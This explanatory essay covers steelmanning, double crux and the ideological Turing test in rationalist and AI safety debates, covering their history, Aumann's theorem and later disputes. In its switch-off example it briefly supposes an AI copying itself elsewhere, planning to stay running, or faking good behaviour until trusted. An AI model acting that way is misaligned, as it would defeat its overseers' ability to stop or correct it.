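# Steelmanning and double crux in AI safety debates

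## Where the norms came from and what they were meant to achieve

Steelmanning and double crux are norms for handling disagreement. A person who steelmans a view answers the strongest version of it, whether or not its holders argue for it that way. Two people who double crux look for one underlying claim that would change both their minds. Both norms took shape in the rationalist community, which formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from the late 2000s. Its members wanted to reason better, and many worried that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They were among the first to argue this at length, and for years they debated it mostly with one another.

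### The institutions and their dates

LessWrong is a discussion site where members post essays and readers vote them up or down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a Berkeley nonprofit whose workshops taught reasoning techniques, including double crux.

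These bodies were formally separate, but some of the same people were involved in more than one. Yudkowsky wrote the essays from which LessWrong grew. Anna Salamon worked at MIRI, under its earlier name, before co-founding CFAR. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded both MIRI and CFAR. The two nonprofits also ran joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which Buck Shlegeris mentioned in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* included material to help participants think more effectively.

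The main dates are these:

- 2000: Yudkowsky and two donors set up the Singularity Institute, which took the name MIRI in 2013.
- November 2006: Overcoming Bias opens, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky argue there about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.
- Early 2009: LessWrong opens, stocked with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias.
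- 2012: CFAR starts work.
- 29 November 2016: Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, publishes the essay on double crux on LessWrong. CFAR puts a copy on its own site.
- 3 December 2016: Salamon announces that CFAR will aim its work at AI safety.

LessWrong's archive gives the essay a later date, 2 January 2017 (LessWrong, 2017). But the essay was already on the site's front page in early December with the November date (LessWrong, 2016), and other posts on the site linked to it from 30 November onward. The technique is older than either date, since Sabien introduced it as something CFAR staff already used among themselves and should have explained publicly long before.

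The people who invented double crux also taught it, practised it on each other and wrote most of the early reports, which makes it harder to tell whether the norms work. Some of them saw this problem. In a comment on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* (2020), an essay by Eli Tyre, the CFAR instructor who had taught the method most, one defender conceded living in the "bubble that literally invented Doublecrux" and said that experience there might not generalize.

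### Why a group worried about AI cared how to disagree

The community's central question was whether people could control a machine far more capable than themselves. When the debate began, nobody could test this, because no such machine existed, nor anything close enough to serve as a model. Pessimists added that if the first such machine escaped human control, there might be nobody left to run a second trial. Optimists disagreed, but they too had to reason from analogy, for instance from economic history.

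People still had to choose careers and decide whether to give money or raise an alarm. In most sciences, people eventually abandon a bad argument when results contradict it. In AI safety, a bad argument could last for decades, and the only check available was another person who disagreed and could say why.

In the December 2016 announcement on LessWrong, Salamon wrote that AI safety efforts were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" (how a group forms its beliefs) than by the number of people who endorsed them. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, alone and together, within the fairly small groups working on existential risk. Salamon was wary of spreading a viewpoint without the reasoning that had produced it.

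That is a narrow aim, and it fits poorly with what Sabien had written four days earlier, when double crux was one of CFAR's most promising candidates for outreach. A method for colleagues who trust each other can assume a lot. Sabien knew this, and distinguished conversations in which both people have agreed to use the method from those in which only one has heard of it. Sabien warned that an invitation to discuss the reasons behind one's beliefs "sounds like a trap" to someone who is already angry.

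Colleagues who already took AI risk seriously still disagreed about what the problem was and what to do about it, and those disagreements determined who worked on what. Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" would think their research direction misguided.

Evidence has since begun to arrive, because there are now capable systems to study, but it has not ended the argument. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accused MIRI's side of retreating from a bold claim to a safer one. Sabien replied that MIRI's predictions about deception and "emergent drives" were things "we have been saying for years", and that current machines were bearing them out. Data can settle a dispute only if the parties agree on what the data would mean, and double crux was an attempt to get that agreement in advance.

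### Why honest reasoners were supposed to agree

The rationalist community saw agreeing to disagree, which most people consider good manners, as closer to an admission of failure. CFAR's copy of Sabien's essay lists it among unproductive responses to disagreement, along with shouting one's conclusion louder and deciding that the other person is stupid or biased. Sabien wrote that it keeps the peace "at the cost of truth-seeking and actual progress".

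Behind this attitude stood a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976, in a paper called *Agreeing to Disagree*. It concerns two people who meet these conditions:

- They have a common prior: before seeing any evidence, they assign the same probabilities to everything.
- Each then learns something, possibly very different things, and updates by the rules of probability.
- Their resulting credences in some claim are common knowledge. Each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

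Aumann proved that the two credences must then be equal. The two people need not have shared any of their evidence.

For the proof, let A be the claim and P the common prior. Each person's knowledge divides the possible worlds into cells. The person can tell which cell the real world is in, but cannot tell apart the worlds inside it. Let M be the smallest set of worlds that includes the real one and consists of whole cells for both people. If it is common knowledge that the two people's credences in A are q₁ and q₂, then the first person would hold credence q₁ in every one of their cells inside M. So for each such cell C, P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C). Adding up over these cells gives P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M), so q₁ is the probability of A given M. The same sum over the second person's cells shows that q₂ is also the probability of A given M, so q₁ = q₂.

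For example, a bag holds either two red balls for every blue one or two blue for every red, and Ann and Bob each start with a 50 percent credence that it is mostly red. Ann draws two balls, putting each one back, and both are red. A red draw is twice as likely from a mostly red bag, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. Bob draws one ball, which is blue, and his odds fall to 1:2, or 33 percent. Each knows how many balls the other drew, but not the colors.

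They now tell each other only their credences. Ann's 80 percent can only have come from two reds, and Bob's 33 percent only from a blue, so both can multiply the odds, 4:1 by 1:2, and get 2:1, or 67 percent. Averaging their credences would have given 57 percent. If Bob had also drawn two reds, both would have announced 80 percent and then moved up to 94.

Drawing on such results, Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people who knowingly go on disagreeing mostly do so by assuming that they reason better than the other side, an assumption they would not accept from anyone else. A reader who accepted this argument would see a lasting disagreement between two thoughtful people as a sign that at least one of them was doing something wrong.

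Real disputants, however, usually start further apart than Ann and Bob did. Suppose Ann had started at 90 percent and Bob at 10. After pooling the same three balls, Ann would be at 95 percent and Bob at 18. They would still be far apart, even though they had the same evidence and neither had made an error. In disputes about AI, much of the disagreement is over starting points, such as how likely it is, before looking at any particular system, that a machine more capable than its makers would share their goals. There is no agreed way to set that probability.

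People also lack common knowledge of each other's credences, and seldom know them even roughly. *Double Crux*, Sabien's version of the essay for CFAR's handbook, retells a story from Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* about Sherman Kent of the CIA. In the 1950s Kent's analysts all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, and Kent then discovered that they had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent. Even an exact number would not be enough. Ann could work backward from Bob's 33 percent because she knew what he might have seen, but nobody can work backward from "a 30 percent chance that AI ends in disaster" to the readings, conversations and hunches that produced it. People have to exchange their reasons instead, which is slow.

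Double crux is slow enough that many people never do it. A commenter under Tyre's essay complained of seeing people use Aumann's theorem "as a cudgel", when agreement in the most interesting cases takes a great deal of work that the participants almost never all want to do. Tyre broadly agreed, and reported setting aside at least four hours for a serious conversation. Most of that time went on dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's ideas into terms the other could use, and less of it went on finding cruxes.

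The theorem also covers only claims that are true or false, while many disputes are about what people want. The running example in Sabien's *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding* (2016) is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. A reader objected that this has no objective answer until somebody specifies what the "should" is for. Sabien replied that people do talk this way, and that turning a loose "should" into a definite claim is part of the process. That works when the "should" depends on a factual claim, but two people who care about different things can still disagree after specifying exactly what they mean.

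So the theorem gives no reason to expect that two real people arguing about AI will end up agreeing. Sabien drew a weaker conclusion from it, that a disagreement is a sign that the two people have different information or reason differently, and is therefore worth looking into. Sabien also listed base assumptions among the things that can differ, which allows for Ann's 90 percent and Bob's 10. The handbook version opens with a warning that the extension from Aumann's ideal reasoners to disagreements of all kinds rested on informal theories and had "yet to receive formal study".

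### What "resolving" a disagreement can mean

Sabien's essay first appeared on LessWrong with the subtitle "A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement", which has since been changed to "A Strategy for Mutual Understanding". The essay includes no explanation of when or why. LessWrong's wiki still cites the old title in an entry that also mentions Tyre's 2020 essay, so the old title was in use at least that late, though whoever wrote the entry may have been working from memory. The archive's date of January 2017 doesn't show when the subtitle changed, because the site displays the current title beside that date regardless of when the change was made.

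The newer subtitle fits the text better. As early as 2016, Sabien argued that two people have won once they find a double crux, even if they have not settled it, because they now agree on what the answer depends on. In the handbook, Sabien wrote more bluntly that the victory condition "isn't the complete resolution of the argument". The old subtitle probably raised hopes that the method was never designed to meet, though this is a guess from the wording.

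Members of a Chicago meetup tried the method soon after Sabien's essay came out, and one of them described the results in the comments. Their practice topics included whether the rationality movement spent too much of its energy on AI safety. They called the exercise a moderate success, but they could not tell whether they were finished once they had thought of a test that would settle the question, or whether they also had to find out the result.

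"Resolved" can in fact mean at least five different things, and a conversation can achieve one of them without the others:

1. Convergence: the gap between two people's credences narrows. If they begin at 60 and 90 percent and end at 70 and 80, it has gone from 30 points to 10.
2. Agreement about the dispute: both sides name the same claim as the thing they disagree about, and accept that the answer to it would decide the larger question. This is Sabien's victory condition.
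3. Understanding: each side can state the other's view in a form that its holders accept.
4. Movement among onlookers: people who read or hear the exchange change their credences, whatever the speakers do.
5. A joint decision: people who have to act together settle on what to do.

Convergence is the goal most people have in mind, and it is the easiest to measure, by asking both people for a credence before and after. But people also converge because they are tired or because one defers to the other, and they can converge on something false. The measure can also miss real learning. If Ann and Bob both go from 80 percent to 94, the gap between them stays at zero. In a troubling case from the Chicago group, one member changed his mind about how public schools should divide their resources, and then could not reconstruct an argument for the change that convinced him. Another member, arguing about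 whether hospitals should freeze the dead by default in the hope of reviving them, conceded every factual point that had seemed to matter and still had doubts about the conclusion. Presumably the disagreement involved more than those points.

People can agree too easily on what their dispute depends on. A shared crux is progress only if it is easier to investigate than the claim it replaces. In a comment on Tyre's essay, a participant in one of Tyre's training sessions described a disagreement over whether advertising does more harm than good. The double crux they found was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. Both would have changed their minds over that, but it was little more than the original question restated.

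An audience also changes how people talk. Tyre observed that in public a person may refuse to say "if that were true, I would change my mind", since a casual listener can mistake it for a concession. Sabien likewise described public political debate as the opposite of double crux. A private talk may therefore do more for the two people in it but nothing for anyone else, while a public debate may influence hundreds of readers even if neither speaker changes their mind. Influencing readers could well be worth more on a question like AI risk, where a few people do most of the arguing and many others have to decide whom to believe.

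Some at CFAR thought double crux worked best for joint decisions, even though people can make these without agreeing about the facts, by compromising, taking turns or letting one of them choose. In a comment under Sabien's essay, a staff member named Dan gave six examples of disputes well suited to the method, including two co-founders who disagree about whether to put most of their effort into their product and two housemates who disagree about music at a dinner party. In these cases the people will act on the answer and want the outcome to be good, neither has worked out their own reasoning in detail, and each is one of the other's better sources of information.

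In the early disputes about AI, nobody could look up the answer, and an informed opponent was about as good a source as there was. But two researchers who disagree about takeoff can each go back to their own work, whereas housemates who disagree about the music for a party have to settle it before the guests arrive. Success with disputes like the housemates' is therefore weak evidence about disputes like the researchers'.

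## Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Before two people can work out why they disagree, each has to get the other's view right. Rationalists recommend three practices for this: reading charitably, steelmanning, and trying to pass an ideological Turing test. All three guard against attacking a feeble version of what the other side believes, and people often use the names as if they meant the same thing. But each answers a different question:

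- Charity: what did this speaker mean? A charitable listener who could take a remark in several ways takes it in the way that makes it most reasonable.
- Steelmanning: what is the best case for this conclusion, whoever thought of it?
- The ideological Turing test: what do the people who hold this view actually think? You pass by stating the view so well that its holders cannot tell you from one of them.

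Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test differ in who can show that you got it wrong. A speaker can correct a charitable reading by saying "that isn't what I meant". In an ideological Turing test, people who hold the view can spot an impostor. Neither the speaker nor those who hold the view have special authority over a steelman, which fails only if somebody comes up with a stronger argument for the same view.

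Of the three, people most often confuse charity and steelmanning. The psychologist Edward Clint distinguished them in Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning*. Charity applies only when a listener has to choose between plausible readings of an ambiguous remark, while steelmanning changes the argument even when the speaker was clear.

Clint borrowed an example from the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey. One person complains that the Westboro Baptist Church has picketed a synagogue with signs abusing gay people. Another replies that the church is really suggesting that the nation's fate depends on its moral fibre. The signs were unambiguous, so the reply is not charity. Aikin and Casey, who catalogued such distortions in *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2014), call it an "iron man" and consider it a relative of the straw man because it also misreports what somebody said.

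### Older sources

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. He argued that if they cannot answer the other side's reasons, or have never heard them, they have no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill thought people had to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them and defended them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. Where an important truth had no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

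Mill recommended listening to people who actually hold a view, which the ideological Turing test rewards. When no such person was available, he recommended inventing arguments for the view, which is steelmanning.

The principle of charity began as a theory of meaning and had little to do with manners in debate. The philosopher Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s, while asking how to tell whom a speaker is talking about. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule was to choose the person for whom the most statements are true. Four of the five are true of Julius Caesar, so Charles is talking about him and is wrong about Boadicea.

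W. V. O. Quine applied the same thought to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). If a translator's manual has the speakers of an unfamiliar language asserting obvious absurdities, the manual is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are. Donald Davidson went further in the 1970s, arguing that an interpreter who starts out knowing neither what people believe nor what their words mean can work out either only by assuming that they are right about most things. He therefore considered charity a requirement for understanding anyone.

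Interpreting people so that they are right as often as possible can misrepresent what they mean. Richard Grandy showed this in 1973 with a guest who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man with a martini glass, but that man is drinking water and is not a philosopher. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of the guest's sight. A listener who maximizes truth would absurdly take the guest to mean the man in the garden. Grandy instead proposed a "principle of humanity", under which we attribute to people the beliefs we would have had in their place, including mistaken ones. This also seems the better rule for arguments, since an opponent's mistake is often what one most needs to find.

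The best-known rules for doing this in conversation come from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, by way of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who set them out in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Before criticizing someone, Dennett wrote, you should go through these steps in order:

1. Restate their position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way themselves.
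2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then say a word of rebuttal or criticism.

Dennett expected people to listen to criticism more willingly after the first three steps, because by then they have evidence that the critic understands them and shares some of their judgment. Big Think's *Daniel Dennett’s 4 rules for a good debate* presents the rules as a form of steelmanning, but step 1 is narrower, because it lets you improve on what people said only if they still recognize it as theirs. A steelman built on an argument that they have never heard, or dislike, may not meet that condition.

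### The community's own versions

Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, gave the rationalist community its first well-known version of steelmanning in 2008, before the practice had that name. Kaas wrote that if you want to be on the right side of disputes, you will refute your opponents' arguments, but if you want to produce truth, you "will fix your opponents' arguments for them". Kaas added that you must defeat both the argument you meet and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

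Most readers know these lines from *Better Disagreement* (2011), a LessWrong essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and later ran MIRI for several years. Muehlhauser started from programmer and investor Paul Graham's ranking of ways to disagree, which runs from name-calling at level 0 to refuting someone's central point at level 6. He added Kaas's advice as level 7, which is to improve the argument and then refute its central point. His example was the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, an atheist who tried to repair Richard Dawkins's main argument against the existence of God and then showed that even the repaired version failed. Wielenberg agreed with Dawkins's conclusion, so people can steelman an argument without rejecting the view it supports.

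Graham had already allowed critics to answer something slightly different from what an author said if the author seemed to have missed the main issue, as long as they said explicitly that they were doing so. That would prevent much of the confusion between charity and steelmanning, because the listener would know whose argument was being discussed.

In March 2009 Scott Alexander, later known for the blog Slate Star Codex, published *The Least Convenient Possible World* on LessWrong. Alexander had asked someone whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveler whose organs would save ten patients. The person answered that the organs probably wouldn't match, so Alexander asked what the doctor should do if they did. Removing the convenient detail that lets a person dodge the question shows whether they have any other objection. One commenter under Muehlhauser's essay said that LessWrong already knew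 Kaas's idea under Alexander's name. The two ideas are similar, but Kaas wanted people to repair an opponent's argument, while Alexander wanted them to repair the question so that they would notice their own real reasons.

The ideological Turing test came from outside the community. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib in June 2011, in response to a remark by the economist Paul Krugman that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan thought this might well be false and wanted to test it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for human. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. A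 perfect impostor would draw about 17 percent of the votes, the one in six expected from random guessing.

The judges in Caplan's design hold the view being imitated. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a tag page on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, defines the test more loosely, as fooling "outside observers". This makes the test much easier, because a caricature can pass if the judges believe in it too. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a liberal pretending to be a conservative could probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives.

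Even with the right judges, the test measures more than understanding. When a libertarian contributor to a law blog tried to write as a liberal, more readers judged the attempt a failure than a success. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the contributor attributed this partly to readers knowing in advance who was writing, which meant it was never a true Turing test. The other reason given was that the piece used little aggressive rhetoric, which suggests that some readers were judging tone. Another of Caplan's readers expected people with minority views to do well whatever their merits, because they grow up surrounded by the majority's views. That reader, an American Jew, was sure of passing for a Christian far better than any Christian friend could pass for a Jew.

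Caplan also claimed, more boldly, that the test is evidence about who is right. In his view, a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if almost everyone who can explain it comes to accept it. He admitted that this criterion was imperfect, and it works poorly for views that people hold for bad reasons.

### Who first wrote "steel man"

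At least three people have a claim to the first use of the term. Clint traced it to an essay on statistics that Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, published on 31 October 2012. Others cite Chana Messinger's 7 December 2012 post on the blog The Merely Real, which defined steelmanning as addressing the best form of someone's argument "even if it's not the one they presented". Muehlhauser's essay is a year older than either, and he noted in a footnote that people sometimes use "steel man" for an improved form of a position or argument.

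But LessWrong lets authors edit their posts, so Muehlhauser could have added the footnote after the term had caught on. That is unlikely to matter, because two readers used the term in the comments under *Better Disagreement*. GilPanama wrote of making "a steel man, not a straw man", and dlthomas mentioned "the steel man argument you have constructed". LessWrong gives the age of old comments only in years, but these date from mid-2012 at the latest, months before Steinhardt's essay. Neither reader explained the term, as one would expect if the post had already done so.

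So the term was in use on LessWrong before Steinhardt or Messinger wrote. Muehlhauser probably did not coin it either, since he reports in the footnote what other people sometimes mean by it. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, includes a still older example in its entry *steel man*. In 2003, someone on a skeptics' forum joked that a straw man was growing so big and strong that it would soon "morph into a steel man". The joke has little to do with the modern sense.

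Messinger's definition spread furthest. The journalist Conor Friedersdorf repeated it in *The Atlantic* in 2017, and Wiktionary's entry for *steelman* now quotes the passage. The blogger Van Horn (2014) had also come across the term by November 2014, and wrote in *For Whom Do You Argue?* that the idea was old and only the shorthand for it was new.

The definition of steelmanning has changed. The old LessWrong wiki entry, *Steel man*, copied Muehlhauser's footnote, which describes a steel man as an improved form of a position or argument that is harder to defeat than the original. The current entry, *Steelmanning*, defines it as taking a view, opinion or argument and constructing "the strongest possible version of it". That version might share only its conclusion with the original, whereas an improved version still has to start from what somebody said.

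Clint made a similar point by matching kinds of steelmanning to kinds of straw man. A steelmanner can focus on the best of a person's arguments, repair a weak one, or replace them all with a new one. Unlike focusing on the best argument, supplying a new one no longer answers the person, but it may be the most useful of the three for finding out whether the conclusion is true. The later disagreement between Rob Bensinger and Zack Davis over whether steelmanning should be an everyday habit or a specialized tool depends partly on which kind of steelmanning one means.

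### "A dangerous AI could simply be switched off"

Suppose somebody says this at dinner. An uncharitable listener might take it to mean that every AI has a red button which will always work, and reply that no machine does. A more careful listener could end up with any of these versions:

| Version | What it says | A reply that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable reading | If the people running an AI saw it doing harm, they could stop it by cutting the power to its computers. | They might see the harm too late, after the AI had copied itself to computers elsewhere. |
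| Steelman | Chipmakers could build every advanced chip to stop working after a few hours unless several people in different places renewed its permit. Shutdown would then happen by default, and no one would have to notice the danger in time. | Rival companies and states might refuse to use such chips, or build their own without the permits. |
| What the speaker would sign | An AI is a machine and has no will of its own. If it went wrong, its owners would turn it off like any other machine, and it would have no reason to mind. | It needs no will to live. Most goals are easier to reach while the machine is running, so a system that plans ahead may plan to stay on. |

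The listener needs only the sentence and some common sense to arrive at the charitable reading. "Simply" presumably means "without much trouble", and a "dangerous AI" is presumably one that runs on known computers in somebody's building. The speaker would probably accept this reading, but it leaves out why they are so confident, which the listener can learn only by asking. The listener can build the steelman without talking to the speaker, by thinking about how shutdown could be made to work.

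A good reply to one version can fail to answer the other two. The reply about copying doesn't answer the steelman, because the copies would run on chips that also stop. It also does little to persuade the speaker, who sees no reason why a machine would want to copy itself. The reply about rival states is irrelevant to someone who never proposed special chips. The speaker most needs to hear the argument that a planning system would try to stay on, but that argument may not weaken the steelman, since the chips would stop regardless of what the system wanted.

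In the comments on Muehlhauser's essay, dlthomas recommended looking for a rebuttal that works against both the original argument and the steelman. One candidate here is that if an AI behaved well until its operators trusted it, they would see no reason to cut the power, and the people renewing the permits would keep doing so. This threatens all three versions. But it assumes that the AI has some reason to fake good behavior, and a speaker who thinks machines have no will won't accept that. To persuade the speaker, even the broadest reply has to start from what the speaker believes.

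Alexander's question helps the listener find that out. The listener can ask the speaker to suppose that nobody notices the danger for a year, and then ask whether the AI could still be switched off. A speaker who says no was relying on the operators' vigilance, while one who says "of course, why would it stop us?" was relying on the machine having no motive to resist. Other people who say the same sentence may be relying on something else, such as the belief that dangerous systems are decades away. A statement of the view that one of them would endorse could therefore show another that you don't share their view.

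Charity can also turn into steelmanning without anyone saying so. A commenter called xv15 described a tactic for use when a speaker's meaning is all too clear. The listener says "Surely you don't mean this one thing", though the speaker does mean it, and offers a better claim, so the speaker can back down without losing face. This may be kind, and it may even work, but it is a steelman presented as a charitable reading. Somebody who tried it at this dinner might win agreement to the chip permits and never learn that the speaker thought of AI as a kind of appliance.

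### When the best defence is one the holders reject

The speaker at dinner might hate the steelman, which relies on a worldwide system of permits for computer chips. Many people argue against regulating AI by saying it could be switched off, and such a system is about as much regulation as anyone has imagined. A listener who attributed the permit proposal to them would be misreading them, and an impostor who raised it in an ideological Turing test would be found out at once. The steelman is still legitimate, because if the permits would work, a dangerous AI could be switched off, even if the speaker dislikes the method.

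Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. In 1957 Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that this could have helped them because the cracks were close to random. Hunters who return to the places where they last had luck become predictable, and the animals learn to stay away. Moore may have been wrong about the Naskapi, but if he was right, his explanation is an excellent defence of hunting where the bone points. It is also incompatible with the hunters' own belief that the bone showed where the caribou were.

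Moore found the strongest case for the hunters' practice, but abandoned their belief that bones reveal the location of caribou and defended something else. Whether Moore steelmanned their view depends on whether the view is the practice or the belief. Similarly, the chip permits support the conclusion that people could switch an AI off, but not the belief that it wouldn't resist. Anyone who offers a steelman therefore has to say which part of the original they are keeping. *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the common complaint that a steelman often isn't what the other side believes. The complaint is fair when someone presents the steelman as a report of the other side's views, but irrelevant when they present it as their own attempt to answer the question.

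### When a true view rests on bad reasons

Kaas's advice was meant for cases where the speaker's conclusion is true but their reason for it is wrong. Suppose a dangerous AI could be switched off, because it would depend on a few large data centers that people could shut down in time, but the speaker still believes this only because they think machines have no will. If a listener refutes that reason and decides that the conclusion is false too, they have won the argument but moved further from the truth.

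Charity is not much help here. Wilson's rule of making people right as often as possible would tempt a listener to credit the speaker with the point about data centers. Grandy's principle gives the better answer, that the speaker reasons about AI the way most people reason about appliances, and is mistaken. The ideological Turing test has the opposite problem, because a good impostor would reproduce the bad reason faithfully. Caplan's inference would then go wrong. People who understood the view as its holders do would mostly reject it, and by Caplan's standard their rejection would count against the conclusion, even though it is true.

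Refuting an argument should lower your confidence in its conclusion more when the person who made it was more likely to find a good argument if the conclusion were true. Suppose you start with a 50 percent credence that people could switch off a dangerous AI, and assume for simplicity that no argument for a false conclusion would survive scrutiny. If people could switch it off, a casual speaker at dinner might have a 5 percent chance of producing an argument that survives. When the speaker's argument fails, your credence should fall only to 49 percent. An expert who has spent years on the question might have an 80 percent chance, so if the expert's best argument fails, your credence should fall from 50 percent to 17.

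A steelmanner is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the casual speaker than most steelmanners think. Somebody who doubts the conclusion but spends an afternoon trying to defend it might have a 20 percent chance of finding the argument that works. If that attempt fails, the credence should drop only to 44 percent. GilPanama similarly argued that steelmanning should be extremely hard against smart people who have thought carefully about their position, and that anybody who could do it reliably would never need other people to argue with. Mill's advice to hear arguments from those who believe them has the same basis, since believers have usually looked longer and harder for reasons than their critics.

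## The dispute over whether steelmanning is a good norm

In February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a private Facebook thread that he and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, were "both on record" as saying that steelmanning people is bad. Less than a decade earlier, rationalists had admired Steven Kaas for telling them to fix their opponents' arguments.

### How the advice changed

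Some years earlier, a LessWrong member had warned in *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* that the habit could leave people with a poor picture of what others believe. In 2016 the blogger Ozy Brennan published *Against Steelmanning*, and Yudkowsky commented that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication" and that the ideological Turing test was the tool for that. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that he tried to avoid steelmanning as well as straw-manning.

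Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, collected these remarks along with several years of his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He called steelmanning "a useful niche skill" but thought most arguments should be organized around learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests, or finding the claims that would change somebody's mind. He defined passing the test as describing a person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, without necessarily imitating their jargon.

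In reply, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the practice in *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), and Zack M. Davis argued in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that Bensinger had the ranking backwards. In a later review of his own post, Davis accused the community of "a complete inversion" of Kaas's advice. He wrote that people in 2008 fixed their opponents' arguments because they wanted the truth, but that by 2017 they were hearing this was bad, on the authority of two well-known people.

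Davis is right that the tone changed, but "complete inversion" is too strong, because Kaas told people to fix arguments, while Yudkowsky objected to steelmanning *people*. In the same message, Yudkowsky gave reasons and said anyone could look for better arguments on their own as long as they "don't drag the other person into it".

Others had also come to steelman Yudkowsky's and Karnofsky's own arguments. Karnofsky complained that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". One commenter on Davis's post suspected that both men were reacting to people who performed a dialogue with them without engaging with what they thought. Being steelmanned may have made them touchy, but it also gave them evidence that steelmanners lack, because the person who holds a view can best tell when a steelman misses it.

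### The steelman replaces what the person believes

Bensinger argued in 2018 that steelmanners treat the factual question of what somebody believes as a game in which every player deserves a fair share of points. Replacing a person's mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's actions harder to understand. He would prefer people to say openly that they want to change the subject to something that someone's remark reminded them of.

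Karnofsky applies the point to decisions, trying to find and address the premises behind someone's most important ones. Suppose the dinner guest who thinks machines have no will ran an AI company. The company would build its systems assuming they have no reason to resist being switched off. A critic who answered only the proposal for chip permits would not have addressed what the company was going to do.

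The best reply came from a commenter under Bensinger's post, who argued that when one philosopher publishes a criticism of another's paper, readers mainly want to know whether the paper's conclusion is true. If the paper's argument is bad but a similar one is good, the critic has to notice the good one, or philosophers will keep assessing particular arguments without settling whether the conclusion is true. The commenter also gave the example of a couple planning a family vacation. If Bob keeps proposing ways to include Fun Park and Alice keeps rejecting them, Alice should spend some time looking for a workable plan herself.

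Someone answered that any good treatment of a question must include the strong arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them. In ordinary conversation, though, people seem to slide from "here is a better argument for your claim" to "here is a better claim than yours". This limits the objection, because philosophers who repair an argument keep the conclusion fixed, so nobody loses track of what is in dispute.

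A steelman can help even if it changes the original claim. Another commenter had argued for more than an hour with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with a world in which everything has a cause. At the end, the opponent said that the commenter's view had to be right in some sense, because God already knows the future, and that the real objection was to its misleading wording. If the opponent had offered that interpretation early on, they could have spent the hour on their actual disagreement.

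In such cases, Yudkowsky suggested telling the other person that you reject their reason for a claim but will grant the claim for a different reason, then asking whether that is enough to move on. This requires being ready for them to say no because their original reason matters later in their argument.

### Critics build steelmen from their own assumptions

Brennan's main point was that a critic is an unreliable guide to the best version of a view. The economist Noah Smith made the same point in *Against steelmanning*, published on Noahpinion, after turning down a *Washington Post* editor who wanted a series of articles steelmanning Donald Trump's economic proposals. Smith tried the exercise on mass deportation, which he opposes. The best case he could honestly make was that deportation does little good but law and order must come first, which supporters would find feeble. He could also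 argue that it would make room for more legal immigration, but supporters probably don't want that. They might well conclude that he was making their case badly on purpose.

The trouble is worse when people want different things. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* described two people who favor rival policies, each to serve a different value. The first person steelmans the rival policy as a means to their own value, shows that it serves that value poorly, and considers the dispute settled. For example, someone who cares most about preventing an AI catastrophe might steelman the free release of powerful models as a way to let more researchers find their flaws. They could refute that argument and never learn that their opponent wanted to keep a few companies from holding all the power.

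Checking the steelman with the other person should catch this, but the post's author said it doesn't when worldviews differ enough. The author described exchanging hundreds of emails over months with another LessWrong user, who kept proposing improved versions that the author had to correct. This is one side of a bitter quarrel, and the other user never said that he was steelmanning. At most, it shows that asking for confirmation can fail.

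Davis replied with an analogy from programming. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with changes of his own, which the colleague may then improve again. Each knows things the other doesn't, so they do better together than either would alone. The analogy works best where both people agree on what the program is for and can run it to see whether it works. People who argue from different assumptions usually have no such test, and each may sincerely think the other's changes made the argument worse.

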